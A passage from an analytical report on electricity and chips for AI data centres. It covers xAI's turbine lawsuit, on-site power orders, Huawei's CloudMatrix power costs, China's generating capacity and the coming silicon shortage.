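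The NAACP alleges in its complaint that xAI installed at least 27 turbines without permits between August and December 2025, with a combined capacity of 495 MW. The plaintiffs estimate that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold for a full review, but nobody measured emissions at the site. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, says the nearest homes are half a mile away and an elementary school is a mile away. The regulator, MDEQ, has maintained that mobile turbines did not need emission controls.

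In March 2026 the state's permit board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines to replace the 27, the Mississippi Free Press reported. The NAACP appealed against that permit too. xAI kept adding temporary turbines. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) cites court filings that put the number at 57 by June. It also describes a separate lawsuit by residents who say the noise keeps them awake.

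The Justice Department asked the court in June to dismiss the case against xAI, and a Defense Department official testified that the lawsuit threatened national security because the military uses xAI's Grok models, the news site ESG Dive reported. The court refused the Justice Department's request on 19 October. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's own request, ruling that the turbines are not "mobile sources" and that the regulator's advice to xAI does not bind the court. The lawsuit can proceed, but Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

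The NAACP is asking for fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted 27 turbines as 27 violations, the maximum would be $3.4 million a day, less than the $5.5–6.6 million a day that a 200 MW data centre earns by SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimate. The NAACP has also requested an order to switch the turbines off, which would hurt xAI much more.

The ruling matters to other developers because the exemption helped xAI move quickly. Pandey and colleagues say that an air permit can take a year or more even in Texas. That wait would cancel out a six-month head start, though on-site power would still arrive sooner than a grid connection that is five years away.

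### Orders, working plants and the 2027 forecast

By September 2026 SemiAnalysis was tracking 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site AI power, about 20 GW of them from the second quarter alone. On paper that is more than the 63 GW shortfall Patel had described a year earlier. Yet Holbrook and colleagues expected only about 3 GW of American data-centre capacity to run on such power by the end of the year. (Elsewhere in the same article they write that 3 GW is already running.)

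The 3 GW total is critical IT power, while the 75 GW total is generating equipment, which must also power cooling and include spares. The Shackelford County campus has 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computing. At that ratio, 3 GW of computing needs about 5 GW of generators, or roughly 7% of the 75 GW companies have ordered. The public grid still supplies most new data centres, and SemiAnalysis does not expect on-site power to serve more than half of them until 2028.

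*Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, independently supports the scale of the plans. It identified 46 US data centres that intend to generate their own power, with a combined 56 GW, about 30% of all planned capacity. Developers announced 90% of these projects in 2025. Cleanview distrusted press releases, so it looked for permits and purchases, and found specific equipment deals at about two-thirds of the projects. Its total still includes projects that have bought nothing, which makes it weaker evidence of commitment than binding orders would be, but outsiders can't check SemiAnalysis's order book.

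SemiAnalysis expects construction to speed up sharply. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecast in October that companies would add more than 50 GW of data centres in 2027. The figure is apparently worldwide, since the paper compares it with everything the world had built up to 2024. Brad Gerstner, of the investment firm Altimeter, had said on the All-In Podcast that a SemiAnalysis figure of 43 GW for 2027 was too aggressive, and that his "hunch" was about 25 GW.

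The firm replied with pictures of 40 campuses due in 2027, totalling more than 24 GW. Most are over half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already in place outside, and SemiAnalysis says hundreds of other sites are also well advanced. This is strong evidence against Gerstner's hunch, although it does not prove that every site will have power on time, and a shortage of chips could leave some finished buildings empty. Gerstner would be right only if many of the 40 campuses slipped into 2028 or almost nothing else opened in 2027.

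## Whether China's power makes up for weaker chips

American developers are buying engines and fuel cells because they cannot get grid connections in time. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, argued that China, by contrast, has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". Two months later, in his June 2025 talk, Patel went further and said that even if Chinese chips are less efficient, it "doesn't really matter".

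Those are different claims, because China could have far more electricity than its AI industry needs and still fall behind if it lacks the chips to use it.

Patel had been making the more modest claim since at least October 2024, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that China was "not restricted at all" in power or data centres. He thought it could build a gigawatt site in six months near the Three Gorges Dam, where Bitcoin miners had once used an estimated 10 GW. He also thought China could easily hide such a site, because he believed a single aluminium mill drew more than 5 GW. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that China could build the world's largest data centre if it had the chips (*Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*).

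In 2024, Patel worried that China might pool the chips it already had. The largest American clusters had about 100,000 GPUs, while Nvidia was selling China more than a million H20s a year, cut-down GPUs that met the export rules. He argued that if the Chinese government put them all in one place, China could match any single American lab by 2025 or 2026. The US blocked H20 sales to China in 2025, which by his count kept about a million GPUs out of the country.

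### How CloudMatrix trades power for performance

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, designs AI chips called Ascend. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips so that each can exchange data directly with all the others. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does the same with 72 of its Blackwell chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that a 910C does about a third as much computing as a Blackwell, and Huawei makes up the difference in numbers:

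- Chips: 384 ÷ 72 ≈ 5.3 times as many
- Computation: 5.3 × ⅓ ≈ 1.8 times as much, or about 1.7 with less rounding
- Power: 4.1 times as much
- Power per operation: about 2.5 times as much (the article's subtitle gives 2.6)

Part of the extra power goes into the network. Nvidia packs its 72 chips into one rack drawing about 120 kW so that short copper cables can connect them. Huawei's system fills 16 racks, which are too far apart for copper, so it uses 6,912 optical transceivers to turn electrical signals into light and back. In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar optical design to connect 256 of its older H100 chips, but never put it into production because it was expensive, unreliable and used too much power. A company with plenty of electricity can accept the higher power use. Patel admired the engineering but said there was no data on how reliable Huawei's version was.

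The power penalty of 2.5 applies to raw calculation in a 16-bit number format. CloudMatrix also has 3.6 times the memory of Nvidia's system and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read that memory. It uses 1.9 times as much power per unit of bandwidth, but only 1.2 times as much per unit of memory. Running a finished model often depends more on memory than on calculation, so the power penalty for that work could be smaller.

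The gap could also be larger, because the comparison leaves out formats of eight bits or fewer, which Nvidia now mainly designs its chips for. In March 2026 Patel warned that raw calculation speeds can be very misleading. He said Blackwell outperforms Nvidia's previous generation by two or three times on paper, but by about 20 times when serving some large models quickly. He also put Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, at about 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, more than six times the 910C's speed.

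### How much power Huawei's chips can use

Huawei designs the 910C in China, but as of April 2025 the chip still depended on foreign factories. Patel and colleagues report that nearly all Ascend 910B and 910C chips contained silicon from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips. US sanctions barred Huawei from buying from TSMC, so it ordered about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips. That was enough for 800,000 of the single-die 910B and 1.05 million of the two-die 910C across 2024 and 2025.

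SemiAnalysis did not work out how much electricity these chips would need, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If a 910C equals a third of a Blackwell, a 910B equals about a sixth.

- 1.05 million 910Cs ≈ 350,000 Blackwells
- 800,000 910Bs ≈ 130,000 Blackwells
- Total: about 480,000 Blackwells, or 6,700 Nvidia racks
- Power at 130 kW per rack: about 0.9 GW
- Power for the same computing on Huawei's systems: 0.9 × 2.5 ≈ 2.2 GW

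Two years' output of Ascend chips would need about 2.2 GW, plus cooling, to do the work of 0.9 GW of Nvidia racks. Extra electricity would not make the Ascends any faster. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using roughly 2 GW, though some of that powered older Nvidia chips.

Memory set a similar limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, and China could not yet make HBM reliably. Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which are equivalent to about 530,000 Blackwells.

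More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was reaching China through a gap in the export rules, which banned the sale of HBM on its own but allowed it inside a finished chip if the chip's performance was below a certain level. Patel and colleagues say that Faraday, a Taiwanese design company, had Samsung's HBM packaged beside a cheap processor and shipped to China. They think the solder was weak so that buyers could easily remove the memory and attach it to one of Huawei's Ascend chips.

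The estimate leaves out chips from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. SMIC was due to reach nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, and in 2024 Patel guessed that each wafer would yield 50–80 good dies. If SMIC had used every wafer for Ascends at the lower yield, it would have made 30 million dies in a year, enough for 15 million 910Cs. Those chips would have needed about 22 GW of power, but also about 120 million stacks of HBM, nine times Huawei's stockpile. In practice SMIC used most of its advanced wafers for phones. In June 2025 Patel said that the only 7-nanometre SMIC chip anyone had found was still a phone chip, although he expected SMIC to make AI chips in high volume that year.

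China also has Nvidia chips, both legal and smuggled, so its total computing power is larger than these figures suggest, but it does not control that supply. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) says Nvidia had arranged to package H200 chips for China after news that Washington would grant export licences.

### Whether China really added "an entire US grid"

In April 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that since 2011 China had added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. In June, Patel said China had done this in seven years. His chart was in terawatt-hours, so he was counting electricity generated, not capacity. The two can grow at very different rates because solar panels and wind farms often run well below full output.

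Both statements are too cautious if judged by generating capacity. China's capacity grew from 2.81 TW in October 2023 (Zheng, 2023, *China's power generation capacity rises 12.6 percent*) to 4.01 TW by May 2026 (Xinhua, 2026, *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts*), an increase of 1.2 TW in 31 months. The entire US has nearly 1.4 TW (American Public Power Association, 2026, *America's Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update*), so at this rate China adds as much capacity as the US has in total about every three years.

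Measured by electricity, China takes much longer to add as much as the United States generates in a year. Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026) puts Chinese consumption that year at 10,400 TWh, about twice the 2015 level according to official figures carried by Webull (2025), an investing platform. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Wind and solar generated a record 17% of U.S. electricity in 2025* puts that 17% at 760 TWh, which implies that American plants generated about 4,500 TWh in total. If Chinese consumption grew steadily over the decade, it rose by that amount in about eight years, close to Patel's figure of seven.

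Most of the difference comes from wind and solar. They made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22% of its output that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026).

| | China | US |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 4.01 TW | Nearly 1.4 TW |
| Electricity in 2025 | 10,400 TWh used | About 4,500 TWh generated |
| Capacity added in 2025 | Over 430 GW of wind and solar alone | 53 GW of all types |

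According to NAM's *U.S. Electric Generating Capacity Expected to Reach Record High in 2026* (2026), the US capacity addition was the largest since 2002, and developers plan to add 86 GW in 2026.

China's electricity consumption grew by about 500 TWh in 2025, equivalent to a constant load of 57 GW. The 2.2 GW for Huawei's chips would use about 19 TWh a year, or two weeks' worth of that growth. Even the hypothetical 22 GW, which assumes SMIC makes only Ascends, would use less than half of one year's growth.

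"No Power Constraints" is still an exaggeration for the country as a whole. In July 2026 China's electricity industry association expected supply to match demand nationally but to be tight in some regions in summer, according to Zhitong Finance's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026). A national surplus also does not guarantee a connection at a particular site. But China is spending heavily on transmission. Its grid companies exceeded their 2021–2025 investment plan by 24% and intend to spend another 40% on top of that by 2030, over $746 billion in all, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

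### What China had built by late 2026

SemiAnalysis began tracking Chinese data centres building by building in September 2026. Published estimates of the country's capacity differed by a factor of 15. Everlyn and colleagues counted more than 1,000 sites totalling over 24 GW, compared with 56 GW in the US by the end of 2026. About 20 GW more in China has a delivery date, and companies have announced about 30 GW beyond that.

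If all these data centres ran at full capacity, the American ones would use about 490 TWh a year, not counting cooling, or 11% of the electricity the US generated in 2025. The Chinese ones would use 210 TWh, or 2% of China's consumption. China's data centres have less than half the power capacity of America's, though its grid delivers more than twice as much electricity, so something other than generation is limiting that capacity.

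Construction isn't holding China back. Everlyn and colleagues found that Chinese companies routinely deliver 100 MW sites in under 12 months, with few labour shortages or protests. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, where the wind-turbine maker Envision plans up to 800 MW of computing for two internet companies. Envision delivered the first 120 MW within a year, in August 2026, at a reported one-fifth of US costs, and expects to finish the campus by the end of 2027.

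Envision builds its own wind farms and a dedicated power line to supply the site, and makes the batteries that smooth the site's load. In one 5 MW hall, electronic transformers convert grid power directly into the 800-volt direct current that the racks use, which removes the need for several pieces of equipment. American companies are still planning that design. The cooling system has no central chillers, as is common in Inner Mongolia. Labour is plentiful, and nearly 30,000 construction workers were working on 22 data-centre projects in the surrounding industrial zone.

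One campus in a windy region with strong official support can't represent all of China, and some of the figures come from its owner. SemiAnalysis also sells the Chinese dataset that these articles introduce. Tan and colleagues plan to examine constraints on Inner Mongolia's data centres, including power, land and water. Envision builds such projects partly to create demand for its own turbines and batteries. Their returns are low, so an American company might not want to copy them.

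China also has many empty data centres. Everlyn and colleagues say this is mainly because developers built them for small customers who rented a few racks at a time, whereas AI companies want whole buildings with far more power. China can therefore have many vacancies and still be short of suitable AI space, so the vacancies do not prove that a lack of chips is keeping the buildings empty.

Chinese companies' activity abroad is better evidence. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data-centre capacity that Chinese hyperscalers lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to about 4 GW. These companies also rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western cloud providers. If they mainly needed cheap buildings and electricity, they would have little reason to go abroad. They most likely do so to use chips that they cannot import.

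Everlyn and colleagues say export restrictions have not stopped Chinese companies from building AI data centres and filling them remarkably fast. Yet in his worldwide count for 2026, Patel puts China's new AI computing at under 3 GW.

Lower spending explains part of China's gap with the United States. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Amazon alone planned to invest about $200 billion that year, according to Patel. The Chinese total excludes ByteDance, the country's biggest spender, which occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity.

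### What inefficient chips cost to run

China has abundant electricity, but its data centres could still spend more on it than US ones for the same calculation. If they use 2.5 times as much power per operation, the electricity would cost about 2.8 times as much at the 2024 prices that SemiAnalysis compared. To match the US cost, a Chinese data centre would have to pay about $0.033 per kWh instead of $0.092.

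This matters less than it sounds, because electricity is a small part of a cluster's cost. In October 2024 Patel estimated that the cost of owning an Nvidia cluster was roughly 80% servers, 10% data centre and 10% power. Suppose such a cluster costs 100 units in the US. The same computing on Huawei's systems would need 2.5 times the data-centre capacity, but at Galaxy's prices each megawatt would cost a fifth as much.

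| | Nvidia in the US | Huawei in China |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and chips | 80 | 80 (assumed equal) |
| Data centre | 10 | 5 |
| Electricity | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 113 |

Huawei's hardware would have to cost about 16% less per unit of computing to close the gap. Companies short of computing would probably pay the extra 13% anyway, so Patel was nearly right about cost when he said inefficiency doesn't matter. His argument fails because of the number of chips China needs. If a chip has a third of Blackwell's performance, China has to make three times as many, and it was struggling to make enough.

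### If chips become the limit everywhere

By 2026, SemiAnalysis expected American companies to face the same problem. TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on space data centers, the TSMC bottleneck returning in 2027* (2026) summarises a February interview in which Patel predicted that chips would replace power as the main limit by 2027. A month later, Chiam and colleagues wrote that the industry was already "firmly in the silicon shortage phase". In October, Ontiveros and colleagues said only that memory and processors might become the main constraint in 2027–28.

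Chiam and colleagues describe a bottleneck in TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which all the main AI chip families are adopting in 2026. They expect AI to take just under 60% of its output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, displacing chips for phones and PCs. TSMC has run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor for its machines, and will not be able to meet demand for about two years. Memory makers have the same problem, and HBM makes it worse because it needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory.

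In remarks to investors quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, likewise said that cloud companies had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier and now called TSMC's silicon the bottleneck. Those companies have a reason to tell him that, because they want TSMC to build more factories, but their complaint is consistent with the wafer figures.

A chip shortage makes spare electricity less valuable in the short run, since an American developer who secures power early earns nothing from it until the chips arrive. China benefits even less from its surplus because its companies have little access to the most advanced chips. Those chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and none of its EUV revenue comes from China.

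However, scarcity makes inefficient chips more attractive. In March 2026 the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Patel whether American companies might return to older 7-nanometre factories, as China has. Patel thought it unlikely but possible, because the extra computing could be worth the higher cost and power use. If they did, anyone with spare electricity could run more of these chips, which would give China an advantage.

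China would first have to make far more of these chips. Patel expects it to produce its own deep ultraviolet machines, the older type that SMIC uses, by 2030. He guessed that it would make about 100 a year, compared with the hundreds that ASML makes now, but called this "a shot in the dark". He also expects China to have working EUV machines by then, but not in volume. If AI takes longer to pay off than American investors hope, he said, China could use that time to build a complete chip industry and overtake the West.
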